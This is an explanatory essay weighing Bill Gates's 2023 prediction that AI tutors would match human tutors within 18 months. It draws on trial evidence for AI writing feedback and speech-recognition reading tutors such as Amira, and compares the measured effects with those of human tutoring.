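# Bill Gates's 2023 forecast that AI tutors would match human tutors within 18 months

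## What did Gates predict, and what would count as coming true?

On April 18, 2023, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and co-chair of the Gates Foundation, made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) in schools at the ASU+GSV Summit, an education-technology conference in San Diego. ChatGPT was then less than five months old. It runs on a large language model, a system that can write and converse because it has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers were already using such models to build AI tutors, software that explains material, asks questions and gives feedback to one learner at a time.

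Gates said that AI would become as good a tutor as any human. He also said that within 18 months it would give feedback on writing and improve what schools could do in math. Several news outlets merged these statements into a forecast that chatbots would teach children to read within 18 months. The deadline was October 18, 2024, counted from the day of the talk.

### The talk

Gates shared the stage with Jessie Woolley-Wilson, chief executive of DreamBox Learning, which makes math software for schools, and they talked mostly about math teaching before turning to AI. Gates said that over the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing." He added, "And then they will amp up what we're able to do in math." The 18 months covers both predictions. Although "and then" could place the math after that period, later in the conversation he spoke of the magic the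 software could already perform with text and expected the same "within the next 18 months for math as well." Both claims are modest, since an aide works under a teacher who remains in charge and Gates left open how large the improvement in math would be.

Gates gave no date for the human-tutor claim, which came earlier in the conversation. He called a personal tutor the gold standard of learning, someone who watches a pupil's fatigue and interests and keeps adapting. He said AI would be "as good a tutor as any human ever could." His closest statement to a timetable, "we're not that far," was about a lesser milestone, a dialogue in which the software helps pupils see what they are missing. By his account, even that did not exist yet. There were only pilots, such as Khanmigo, the chatbot tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy had launched a month before on OpenAI's model GPT-4.

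Gates expected people to be "most stunned" at first by AI as a "reading research assistant." Such an assistant finds, summarizes and explains texts for someone who can already read. He did not mention teaching a five-year-old which sounds letters stand for at any point in the conversation.

Gates's confidence came largely from one demonstration. In mid-2022 he had told the OpenAI and Microsoft teams not to bother him until their model could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. He later told Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, on the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023) that he had demanded the top score and expected the task to give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. OpenAI returned within about three months with a model that answered nearly every question correctly. Gates concluded that software could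 now read and write fluently. Earlier programs had given pupils almost no help with an essay beyond grammar, but he thought the new models could already point out unclear passages and points missing from a summary, as a good teacher does. He also argued that there were enough recorded examples of good tutoring to train a model on.

The models of 2023 were weak at math, and Gates explained why. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, which helps the model capture their meaning. This doesn't work well for numerals, because almost any number can appear next to any other. The models also spent the same amount of computation on every piece of text they produced, however hard the problem was. Gates expected the leading developers to add, over the following year, some way for a model to adjust its computation to the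 difficulty of the problem, and his math prediction depended on this. Khan described a simple version of it on the podcast four months later. Khanmigo judged pupils' math answers much better once his team had it write out its own working privately before it replied.

Gates hedged his forecast more than the coverage suggested. He said AI would not immediately help with motivation, and that only a very small share of pupils keep practicing when software offers unlimited practice. In math, he said, the bottleneck was teacher adoption. Schools already had tools that, if fully adopted, would raise math scores by more than they had risen in the previous 20 years. But programs that work well with hand-picked, talented teachers often do worse with teachers who never wanted them. "The over-optimism about the impact of technology is constant," he told an audience of people who sell it. These cautions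 separate what the software can do, whether pupils and teachers use it, and how much the pupils then learn.

### How the press merged the statements

Some reporters distinguished Gates's 18-month forecast from his prediction that AI would match human tutors. GeekWire, a technology news site, wrote in the week of the talk that AI would "eventually" be as good a tutor as any human, and applied the 18-month timeline to math. In May, The PIE News' *It's really about the blend* (2023) reported that AI would serve as a teacher's aide within 18 months and quoted Gates's admission that it did not yet equal a human tutor.

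The version that spread came from a CNBC story by Tom Huddleston Jr., published on April 22, 2023, whose headline said that AI chatbots "will teach kids to read within 18 months." The headline combined the date from Gates's sentence about writing feedback with the reading from his sentence about a research assistant. Neither sentence mentioned teaching children. Jacobs (2023), in *Gates*, a blog post of May 2, credited Huddleston and repeated the claim that chatbots would teach reading and writing in 18 months and tutor math later, although Gates had given math the same date. NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) printed the merged forecast above several accurate quotations, none of which contains it. IBTimes UK strayed furthest with the headline *Bill Gates says AI chatbots like ChatGPT can replace human teachers*, which is hard to reconcile with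 a talk in which Gates gave AI the role of a teacher's aide.

### Four readings

The talk and its coverage leave four claims that evidence can test.

The mildest claim is that AI would give useful feedback on writing by the deadline. It is easy to check from the products on sale that such feedback existed, but harder to show that it was useful. Researchers can have a chatbot and experienced teachers comment on the same essays, then ask trained judges to rate the comments without knowing which came from the chatbot. A stricter test is whether pupils who get AI comments write better on a new essay without the software. Because Gates promised an aide, the feedback can pass without matching a teacher's, as long as it is better than what pupils would otherwise get, which is often nothing.

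The math claim involves both the models' own ability at math and how much math pupils learn. The models did get better at math, just inside the deadline. Meyer (2024), in *Bill Gates Tells Oprah About Edtech's Past, Not Its Future*, noted that OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored far higher on a competition math exam than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Meyer, a critic of AI tutoring, added that the same change made the model slower to reply and so worse as a conversation partner for a restless child. For pupils' learning, the fair comparison is with pupils using the older practice software, because Gates spoke of improving on what schools could already do. A comparison with pupils who get nothing would credit AI with gains that ordinary software already delivers.

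A third reading, taken from the headline, is that AI would teach children to read. Gates did not predict this, but many people know the forecast in this form, so it is worth checking. A test would need children who cannot yet read, software that does the teaching itself, and an assessment of whether the children can then sound out words and understand sentences. A chatbot that summarizes a chapter for a 15-year-old would not count as evidence.

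The cleanest test of the human-tutor claim would assign similar pupils to an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither, for the same hours and on the same material, and give them all the same exam. Taken literally, "any human" means the AI must match the best tutor alive. A more practical standard is a tutor a school could hire, and research on tutoring provides a figure for that standard. The October 2024 deadline does not apply to this claim, though it is still fair to ask how far AI had come by then.

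Trials take a year or two to run and publish, so results published after October 18, 2024 still count for the dated claims if they show what the software could do by that date.

### The yardstick

The best evidence on all four comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign pupils or classes by chance to a program or a comparison group. Random assignment spreads keen and reluctant pupils evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the program. Khan said on the Gates podcast that students who spend 30 to 60 minutes a week on Khan Academy grow 20 or 30 percent more than expected, but students who practice that steadily may be keener and might have grown faster anyway. Some studies match users with similar non-users, but pupils with the same test scores and family income can still differ in diligence.

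Researchers express the size of a gain in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. They take the average score of the program group, subtract the average of the comparison group, and divide by the SD:

gain in SD = (program average − comparison average) ÷ SD of the scores

*Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions* (Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a reading test with an SD of 40 points. A program that raises the average score by 10 points has an effect of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25 SD.

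A pupil at the 50th percentile scores higher than half of all pupils. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.07 SD moves that pupil to about the 53rd percentile, 0.14 SD to about the 56th, 0.3 SD to about the 62nd, and 2 SD to about the 98th.

A move from the 50th to the 62nd percentile is large by the standards of education research. Lipsey and colleagues found that effects on standardized reading and math tests rarely reach 0.3 SD, and they call 0.25 SD large. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's review service for education research, counts an effect of 0.25 SD or more as "substantively important" in its *Procedures Handbook, Version 4.0*.

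Few educational interventions improve learning as much as human tutoring. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average gain of 0.288 standard deviations (SD), with 0.290 in literacy and 0.268 in math. Gains tended to be larger in the early grades, when teachers or classroom assistants did the tutoring, and when sessions took place during school at least three days a week. To match human tutors, an AI tutor would therefore have to produce a gain of about 0.3 SD.

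That benchmark may not apply to large programs. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, gathered 265 trials and found an even higher average effect, 0.42 SD. But among American programs measured on standardized tests, the effect was smaller in larger programs, at 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The larger programs tended to have more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring. Since the appeal of AI tutors is that they could reach millions, one could argue that 0.16 SD is the fairer mark for a program of that size. An AI tutor that produced 0.16 SD across a whole school system would match large human tutoring programs but fall well short of the tutoring in smaller trials.

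Kraft and colleagues gave priority to estimates of the effect of offering tutoring, which include pupils who seldom attended. Gains that a software company reports only for its regular users are a more flattering measure, so they aren't directly comparable. A finding of "no significant difference" between an AI tutor and a human one also does not establish that they are equally effective. In a simple trial with 100 pupils in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.28 SD, nearly as large as the whole benefit of a human tutor. Reducing the margin to 0.1 SD requires roughly 770 pupils in each group, fewer if the researchers adjust for earlier scores and more if they assign whole classes instead of individual pupils.

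### Bloom's two sigmas

Promoters of AI tutors often cite a much higher figure. In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem," Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, asserted that tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation). Khan titled a May 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution."

In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas re-examined the evidence for Bloom's figure, which came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. The two students randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to ordinary lessons, tutoring or "mastery learning," which is whole-class teaching with extra quizzes and corrections. After three weeks, the tutored pupils outscored the ordinary classes by about two standard deviations.

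Von Hippel accepts that result but disputes Bloom's interpretation of it. The pupils were learning probability or map-making, chosen because they knew nothing about either, and the test covered only those three weeks. Narrow tests like this inflate effects. A 1982 review found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on tests that researchers had written and by 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones. The tutored pupils also got the extra quizzes and corrections, and about an hour more instruction a week. The mastery-learning group, which had the quizzes but no tutor, gained about 1.1 SD, so roughly half of the two-sigma gain came from something other than tutoring. The tutors had special training, and tutoring replaced class lessons, whereas most tutoring programs add to them.

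Nobody has replicated the full effect of 2 standard deviations. None of the 96 studies in an earlier version of the review by Nickow and colleagues reached it. It would therefore be wrong to fail AI tutors for missing a mark that human tutors also miss. Von Hippel thought that raising scores on a broad test by a third of a standard deviation, cheaply and at scale, would be "a huge triumph." When he wrote in the spring of 2024, about half a year before the deadline, researchers had not published any evidence on the effects of chatbot tutoring.

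### What Gates said later

Gates's claims shifted as he kept returning to the subject. On the podcast with Khan, which aired on August 10, 2023, he compared AI to "a great high school teacher who really marks your essay," which is a larger role than an aide's. But for closing the gap between richer and poorer pupils, he was now thinking in terms of the next ten years. Berger (2023), in *Bill Gates says A.I. will act like 'a great high school teacher'*, concluded from the same conversation that Gates saw AI more as an assistant teacher than as a teacher. Gates also admitted that he had always underestimated how much most students need company when they learn.

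In September 2024, about a month before the deadline, Oprah Winfrey asked Gates on a television special what the best of AI would look like. He described "the dream" of a tutor who is always available and knows how to motivate you, and said that the software "should give us that." A little later he said of personalized lessons that "we can see it's already working pretty well." He had moved from describing a hope to describing a result, but cited no study for the result. Meyer, who transcribed the answer, set it beside nearly interchangeable statements Gates had made about personalized learning software in 2012, 2013, 2016 and 2017. Meyer complained that Gates ought to explain why the earlier software disappointed before promising the same of the new kind. That is a good reason to discount Gates's enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether the new software works.

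Gates's annual letter of January 2026, reprinted in Pringle (2026), has one short paragraph on education. Gates wrote that AI offers a chance at personalized learning that keeps students motivated. He said he had seen this in New Jersey and that it would be "game changing" at scale. In San Diego, he had said that AI would not immediately help with motivation. He also wrote in the letter that when people predict human-level AI or humanoid robots and the deadlines pass, others come to think these things will never happen, which he believed would be a mistake. He did not mention tutors in that remark.

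By late August 2026, Gates had become more pessimistic. In an essay of nearly 6,000 words, he called for new institutions to manage AI. Speaking about AI's effect on society as a whole, he told Axios (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*) that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026) reports his concern about schools, where he wrote that the tool that lets people learn more than ever "could also lead to many people learning less." He cited a 2025 study that linked heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, especially among young people. He still saw a role for AI tutors, which he said should explain new ideas freely but withhold answers when checking whether a student has understood. He also wanted AI to free teachers' time to work with students one on one.

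## Could AI give feedback on writing as well as a teacher?

To comment usefully on an essay, a teacher has to judge whether the argument is sound, whether the evidence supports it, whether the order makes sense and whether a reader can follow the sentences. The teacher then has the harder task of choosing the one or two changes that the pupil is ready to make, since few pupils will act on twenty corrections.

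Giving feedback on writing takes teachers a long time. Khan Academy's *Inside Scoop*, a blog post for teachers, describes a ninth-grade teacher who assigns 100 students a two-page essay and spends 10 minutes on each, or nearly 17 hours in total. Steve Graham, who studies writing instruction at Arizona State University, told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that American teachers assign too little writing, often because they feel they have no time to respond to it.

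Software that scores and comments on essays is much older than ChatGPT. Programs such as Grammarly mostly corrected grammar and wording, one sentence at a time. Programs that judged more than that usually had to be trained separately for each assignment. Developers collected essays on one question, had people mark them, and trained the program to predict the marks. As Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci explain in *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* (2026), this made the programs too costly and inflexible for wide use. Such a program could estimate a score and pick a stock comment, but it couldn't point out that a pupil's third paragraph contradicts the first. A large language model doesn't need marked essays for each assignment. A teacher can give it the question, the source texts and the criteria in ordinary words, and it will write comments specific to each pupil's essay.

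### What schools could use by October 2024

Khanmigo gained an essay-feedback tool in November 2023, seven months after Gates spoke. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Launches Khanmigo Writing Coach* (2024) reports that the tool commented on structure, organization, style and tone, and that 65,000 students and teachers in 53 American school districts piloted Khanmigo that school year. That figure covers the whole chatbot, so probably fewer people used it on essays.

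In July 2024 Khan Academy launched Writing Coach, an upgraded version that guides a pupil from outline to finished draft. Khan Academy says teachers can review all of its feedback and get an alert when a pupil pastes in text from elsewhere. Teachers could use it free with their classes by February 27, 2025, according to an update to Robertson's *Introducing Khan Academy’s New Academic Essay Feedback Tool*, the announcement of the original version.

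German pupils had a free tool even earlier. Researchers in Munich opened PEER, which runs on a version of GPT-3, to the public in early 2023. Bühler and colleagues counted 23,650 genuine texts submitted to it between December 2023 and November 2024, most of them from academic secondary schools.

### How good the comments were

The most direct comparison comes from Steiss and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students’ writing*. They had ChatGPT comment on 200 history essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, which 16 experienced educators had already commented on for another project. They used GPT-3.5, an older model than the GPT-4 behind Khanmigo. Researchers then rated both sets of comments on a five-point scale for five qualities: attention to the goals of the assignment, clear directions, accuracy, focus on what the pupil most needed to work on, and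 a supportive tone.

The educators averaged 4.0 and ChatGPT 3.6. The educators did better on every quality except responding to pupils' reasoning and use of evidence, where ChatGPT was slightly ahead. ChatGPT did well given how strong the educators were. Most of them had taught writing for more than 15 years or had similar experience, and they received three hours of training and extra pay, according to The Hechinger Report. They spent 20 to 25 minutes on each essay, at least twice the time in Khan Academy's example. But ChatGPT's first comments were poor, and the researchers reworked their instructions until the comments improved, which a busy teacher might not do. The raters weren't told who had written which comments but could often guess from the style.

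Some of ChatGPT's comments were wrong. It advised one pupil writing about the Montgomery bus boycott to mention the bus company's lost revenue, which the essay already did. On another essay, it appeared to endorse a historical mistake that the human marker had corrected. The educators' advantage was clearest with the strongest and weakest writers, because educators could suggest that a strong writer answer a counterargument and could find something to develop in a fragment. The researchers had to drop two very short essays because ChatGPT offered no feedback on them.

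Students' reactions to AI feedback are mixed. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which students who didn't know the source of the comments rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of their instructors'. For *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) collected nearly 3,000 appraisals from 283 undergraduates in Estonia. The students found the feedback helpful more often than not. About a tenth called it unhelpful, and that share grew towards the end of the semester.

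Ratings of this kind can mislead, because a comment that people like may not get a pupil to rewrite anything. Chatbots praise freely, which helps them on measures like supportive tone. But The Hechinger Report describes a 2023 study in which general praise at the start of a teacher's comments left students believing their work was already good enough. Jennifer Meyer of the University of Vienna (not the critic of AI tutoring with the same surname) therefore told ChatGPT to leave out praise in her own trial, and teachers who saw the results asked why the feedback was so negative.

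### Whether the drafts improve

Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, had 459 upper-secondary pupils write an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. They randomly assigned the pupils to revise with comments from GPT-3.5 or with no comments. The AI group's revisions were better by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and the group also reported more motivation to do the task. So AI feedback was better than none, but the trial doesn't show how it compares with a teacher's.

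Research has not settled whether AI gives feedback on writing as well as a teacher. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in performance. They conclude that AI feedback is "potentially as effective" as human feedback, but their estimates are too imprecise to support much confidence. In the studies that measured progress in language and writing, students who received AI feedback did 0.38 SD better on average, with a margin of error from 0.44 SD worse to 1.19 SD better. Many of the studies also tested older grammar-focused programs, and some compared AI feedback with classmates' comments instead of a teacher's. One of the few that used a chatbot followed university students of English for six weeks and found no significant difference between GPT-4 and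 a trained human tutor.

Lu and colleagues tested something close to what Gates described, an AI that assists the person doing the marking. In an introductory economics course with 354 students at an American university, 11 teaching assistants commented on essays either alone or with suggestions from an AI system called FeedbackWriter. The system checked each essay against the instructors' detailed list of points to cover and drafted a comment on each. The assistants could use, edit or ignore the drafts, and students saw only what the assistants approved. Students whose assistants had the AI's help wrote revisions that were 0.50 SD better than those of students who got feedback from trained assistants working alone, which is a large effect. The gain was larger where the assistants had accepted more suggestions. The result may not carry over to other kinds of writing, because the criteria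 measured whether students understood the economics, not how well they wrote.

Outside such courses, many pupils don't act on the comments. Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, studied pupils in 655 primary and secondary classes. According to Bühler and colleagues, 48% of the 14,236 pupils made no revisions after getting feedback from GPT-4, even though the software prompted them to. In a separate study of 937 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, a fifth made no changes and another 47% revised without improving.

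Use of the Munich tool, which is voluntary, was lower still, with users submitting revised versions of only about 15% of their texts. The revisions were slightly better on average, and the weakest texts improved most. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that ChatGPT does poorly with weak writers, because texts with unusually low first scores tend to score higher the second time anyway, and the researchers had no comparison group to rule this out.

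### Whether pupils write better on their own

A pupil may improve a draft just by accepting the software's suggestions, without learning anything. When Jennifer Meyer's pupils wrote a second essay on a new topic, those who had received AI feedback on the first did no better than the others. They had received only one round of feedback, and Meyer told The Hechinger Report that nobody knows how many rounds pupils would need to learn from it.

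Longer studies have found some lasting gains. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in secondary schools and universities, published up to the end of 2024. Across all types of automated feedback, writing improved by an average of 0.36 SD. Gains in structure and content lasted, but gains in grammar and spelling had disappeared by later tests. Little of the learning carried over to new writing tasks, and the effect of ChatGPT's feedback, analysed separately, was not statistically significant.

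A trial reported in Ates (2026), *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, randomly assigned 48 sections of introductory science courses, with 1,176 first-year students at four universities, to different kinds of feedback on written scientific arguments. Students who got AI comments directly improved their drafts by 0.25 SD more than students who got comments from classmates. On a later task without AI, however, they scored 0.12 SD lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group assessed their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments, and a fourth did the same but also got comments from classmates. On the later task, these two groups scored 0.27 and 0.36 SD higher than students who had only classmates' comments. They also did more work, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time and effort.

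Graham's main worry about AI is "that it becomes the writer." A Turkish math trial gives this worry some support, since pupils who had GPT-4's help did better during practice but worse in the exam. Khan Academy tells parents that programs that rewrite a pupil's sentences are "productivity tools, not instructional tools," and that Writing Coach works differently.

Yet people can learn from a program that does the rewriting. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 participants a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practiced by rewriting a bad cover letter alone, some used an AI tool that rewrote it instantly, and some didn't practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practiced with the tool had typed about a quarter as much as those who practiced alone, but their final letters were 0.38 SD better,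 and the advantage lasted at least a day. In a second experiment, with 2,997 people, practice with the tool improved writing by 0.20 SD more than personal feedback from professional editors did. In a third, people who only read a letter the AI had improved learned as much as people who practiced with the tool, so the benefit came from seeing a good example.

These experiments show that less effort doesn't always mean less learning. They are weaker evidence that AI teaches better than an editor. The tool applied the same five principles that the researchers used to score the letters, which probably favored it. When other readers judged which applicants they would interview, the AI group and the editors' group did equally well. Cover letters are also short and formulaic. A 14-year-old learning to build an argument may gain less from seeing a polished version. Jennifer Meyer warns that using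 AI too early could harm children who haven't yet learned basic writing skills.

The largest trial with school pupils is from Brazil and predates chatbots. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) tested an automated system that prepared final-year pupils for the essay in the national college admission exam. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, summarizes the study in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*. The trial covered 178 public schools and about 19,000 pupils. In 55 schools, the software alone scored practice essays and commented on them. In another 55, human graders added their own marks and comments about three days later. The remaining 68 schools did not use the system.

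Scores on the exam essay rose by about 0.09 SD with the software alone and by the same amount when human graders added comments, although pupils valued those comments. The software's own comments may not explain the whole gain, because pupils in both groups also wrote about 30% more practice essays than the comparison group and discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers, who spent less time on routine corrections. Even so, at least for essays with a fixed format, Gates was too dismissive when he said in San Diego that earlier software had brought essentially no benefit beyond grammar.

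American evidence is thinner. The education company Newsela (2025) summarized a randomized pilot of an earlier version of its writing tool in grades 8 to 11. Pupils who used the tool scored 10 percentile points higher on an end-of-year writing task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The writing claim at the deadline

Gates's prediction that AI would act as a teacher's aide by giving feedback on writing had come true by October 2024. Schools were using such tools, and Meyer and colleagues had already shown that AI comments helped pupils revise. Steiss and colleagues found that experts still gave better feedback than the AI, but Gates had predicted only an aide, and by the time he spoke OpenAI had already released a successor to the model they tested.

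No trial had yet tested whether regular AI feedback makes school pupils better writers. Most had assessed revised drafts, and Lu and colleagues point out that the few that looked at students' results had compared AI with no feedback or with prewritten comments. In their own 2026 trial, which used a stronger comparison, students who had the AI's help wrote much better revisions but did no better on a later economics test.

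## Could AI teach young children to read as well as a human tutor?

A child who can't yet read can't use written comments. The headline version of Gates's forecast, in which chatbots teach children to read, therefore depends on software that recognizes speech, which is a different kind from the essay tools.

### Why a beginner needs a listener

Most five-year-olds know thousands of words by ear. To read them, they have to learn which letters stand for which sounds. They start with single letters, go on to pairs such as "sh" and vowel patterns such as "ea," and practice blending the sounds until they hear a word they know. A child who can do this can read words nobody has taught them. Researchers test the skill with made-up words such as "zib," which a child can't have memorized.

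A beginner who reads "house" as "horse" may not notice the mistake, so someone else has to hear it. Older practice software avoided this problem by having children pick answers from a list. But *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, Education Week, 2025) explains that picking an answer takes different knowledge from producing one, and that children may advance through lucky guesses.

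Teachers have little time to listen to each child read. *Computer-Guided Oral Reading versus Independent Practice* (Mostow, Nelson-Taylor and Beck, 2013) calculates that a teacher who spent a whole two-hour reading block listening to 20 pupils one by one could give each six minutes. It cites a 1988 study in which children got less than five minutes of such help a week.

### How a reading tutor works

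Amira is one of the most widely used reading tutors in American schools, with statewide contracts in 10 states by November 2025. It was formerly the Reading Tutor, which Carnegie Mellon University's Project LISTEN developed to listen to children read. According to Project LISTEN's *Publications*, the researchers first tried it in a school in 1996, 27 years before Gates's talk, with eight third graders and a single computer.

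Mostow and colleagues describe how the 2000–01 version worked. The program showed a story one sentence at a time, and the child read each sentence aloud into a headset microphone. Speech-recognition software compared the child's words with those on the screen. If the child skipped or misread a word, got stuck or clicked for help, the program gave a prompt chosen at random from those that suited the word. It could read the word aloud, sound it out, offer a rhyming word, or explain part of the spelling, such as "ph" making the sound /f/. The child could then reread the sentence or go on. The program also adjusted the difficulty of the stories to the number of words the child read correctly per minute. Amira follows the same basic routine of listening, finding errors and stepping in.

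Speech recognition is the hard part. Children's voices and speech patterns differ from adults', so developers have to train the software on recordings of children. The software also has to ignore classmates talking nearby. The 2000–01 Reading Tutor, which its developers compared to a patient but "somewhat hard-of-hearing grandparent," accepted more than 95% of correctly read words but missed most mistakes.

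The software was better at judging a child's reading overall than at judging single words. Beck, Jia and Mostow (2004), in *Automatically assessing oral reading fluency in a computer tutor that listens*, used its output to estimate pupils' scores on a fluency test given by a person. Within each grade, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.78 with the real scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The software's errors on single words partly cancel out over many pages, which helps it measure progress but not correct the word a child has just misread. Amira's developers have since trained its software on millions of recordings of pupils, so it probably recognises speech more accurately than the version in the early trials.

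A general chatbot such as ChatGPT composes new text in reply to whatever the user types or says, whereas a reading tutor checks what the child says against words set in advance. General AI tools are also unreliable at writing practice stories for beginners, which should mostly contain letter patterns the children have already learned. Schwartz reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tried six commercial tools and often got stories that were too difficult or sounded unnatural. Reading tutors usually take their stories from a fixed library instead.

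### The Reading Tutor against human tutors

The most direct comparison with human tutors is more than 20 years old. *Evaluation of an automated Reading Tutor that listens* (Mostow, Aist and colleagues, 2003) followed 131 second and third graders in 12 classrooms during the 1999–2000 school year. In six classrooms, 58 pupils took turns using the Reading Tutor for 20 minutes a day on their classroom's shared computer. In the other six, certified teachers tutored 34 pupils one-to-one for 20 minutes a day, using the same stories. Another 39 pupils had only their regular lessons.

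Pupils taught by human tutors made significantly larger gains than those using the Reading Tutor on only one reading measure, a test called Word Attack. The two kinds of tutoring had similar effects on third graders' understanding of words. *Computer assisted oral reading helps third graders learn vocabulary* (Aist, Mostow and colleagues, 2001) reports an advantage over regular lessons of 0.56 SD for the computer and 0.72 SD for the human tutors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Second graders' gains in understanding words did not differ significantly between the three groups.

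This was a good result for software of that period, but it doesn't establish that the program matched the teachers. With 58 pupils in one group and 34 in the other, the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 0.42 SD, larger than the average benefit of human tutoring (about 0.29 SD). The one test on which the teachers clearly did better, Word Attack, also matters most for the headline claim. It has children read made-up or very rare words, so it measures whether they can turn letters into sounds. Most second and third graders have already begun to read, so the study provides little evidence about teaching a five-year-old to start.

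### The evidence for Amira

Amira's strongest result comes from a randomized trial of the Reading Tutor in 2000–01, which Mostow and colleagues published in 2013. The program's own developers ran the trial with 178 pupils in grades 1 to 4 at two schools in an affluent suburb. They paired classmates with similar reading scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to the Reading Tutor and the other to silent reading, for 20 to 25 minutes a day over seven months. Evidence for ESSA's *Amira*, a review of research on the program, puts the gain in overall reading scores at 0.64 SD, more than twice the average for human tutoring. The developers reported 1.11 SD because they divided the gain by the smaller spread left after accounting for pupils' earlier scores.

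Both figures depend heavily on one part of the test, reading real words from a list. The Reading Tutor group improved by 1.45 SD more than the silent readers on that part, but did no better on made-up words. Its advantages in fluency and comprehension were under 0.3 SD and could be due to chance. The children seem to have learned to recognize more words without getting better at working out new ones. Silent reading is also an easy comparison to beat when beginners can't read alone, although some first- and second-grade teachers read aloud during that time. The What Works Clearinghouse (2026) gave the trial its top rating for design because the researchers assigned pupils at random and few dropped out, but the comparison was still with silent reading rather than a human tutor.

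More recent studies of Amira covered many more pupils but did not assign them at random. In *Using Amira to Increase Performance on DIBELS Reading Outcomes* (Jeans, 2025), Amira Learning reported on 15,424 pupils in a large Texas district during the 2024–25 school year. The study matched pupils who used Amira with similar pupils who did not and compared their scores on DIBELS, a set of short tests of early reading skills. Amira users scored 0.26 SD higher in kindergarten and 0.06 SD higher in first grade.

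The kindergarten result is close to the average for human tutoring, but the study can't separate Amira's effect from that of a district reform program that gave teachers intensive coaching and centralized support. About 78% of the kindergartners who used Amira attended schools in the program, versus 21% of the comparison group. Jeans left school type out of the final analysis because it did not significantly predict scores, but acknowledged that the reform may have amplified Amira's effect. First graders had a similar imbalance and gained much less, so the reform doesn't readily explain the results either.

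A larger study in Louisiana had less encouraging results. Amira Learning hired the education-technology company Instructure to study pupils in 12 districts during the 2023–24 school year, which ended a few months before the deadline. Shah, Scanlan and Wall (2025), in *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public schools*, matched 39,542 Amira users with the same number of non-users. Users scored 0.11 SD higher in kindergarten, 0.10 in first grade, 0.08 in second and 0.05 in third. Even the kindergarten gain is well under half the average gain from human tutoring.

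These gains may also be less reliable than the study's size suggests. What Works Clearinghouse's *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public Schools* (2026) lists almost identical average spring scores for the two kindergarten groups, 433.0 for users and 433.8 for non-users, so the kindergarten advantage seems to appear only after statistical adjustments.

Most pupils used Amira very little, and only 8% to 19% of users in each grade from kindergarten to third reached the recommended 20 minutes a week. The third of kindergartners who used it most scored 0.21 SD above non-users. More practice may help, or the heaviest users may just have been keener to begin with. Shah and colleagues suggested a randomized trial to check their results. Amira Learning (2024) announced in July that 100,000 Louisiana pupils would gain access in August.

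Other AI reading programs have produced some positive results. Schwartz mentions a 2025 randomized trial in which Dysolve, a program for pupils with reading disabilities, raised reading scores in elementary and middle school. But Matt Burns, a professor of special education at the University of Florida, told Schwartz that the few existing studies were not rigorous enough to justify confidence in AI.

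### When children don't use the software

Two randomized trials from the 2024–25 school year show that there can be a wide gap between having access to an AI reading program and using it. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed program in two American school districts. They randomly assigned pupils to use it alone or with a human helper. The first trial had 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programs, where staff served as helpers. The second had 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3, and the helpers were middle-school students who did well in English.

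Schools were supposed to schedule at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among the pupils assigned to work alone, only 61% in the first district and 53% in the second ever used the program. Average use was 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, while the provider says pupils need 30 minutes to start benefiting. In weeks when pupils logged in, they used the program for about 13 and 26 minutes respectively, but they logged in during only about four weeks of a program that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. The pupils who used it tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education, so the program often missed the children who most needed practice.

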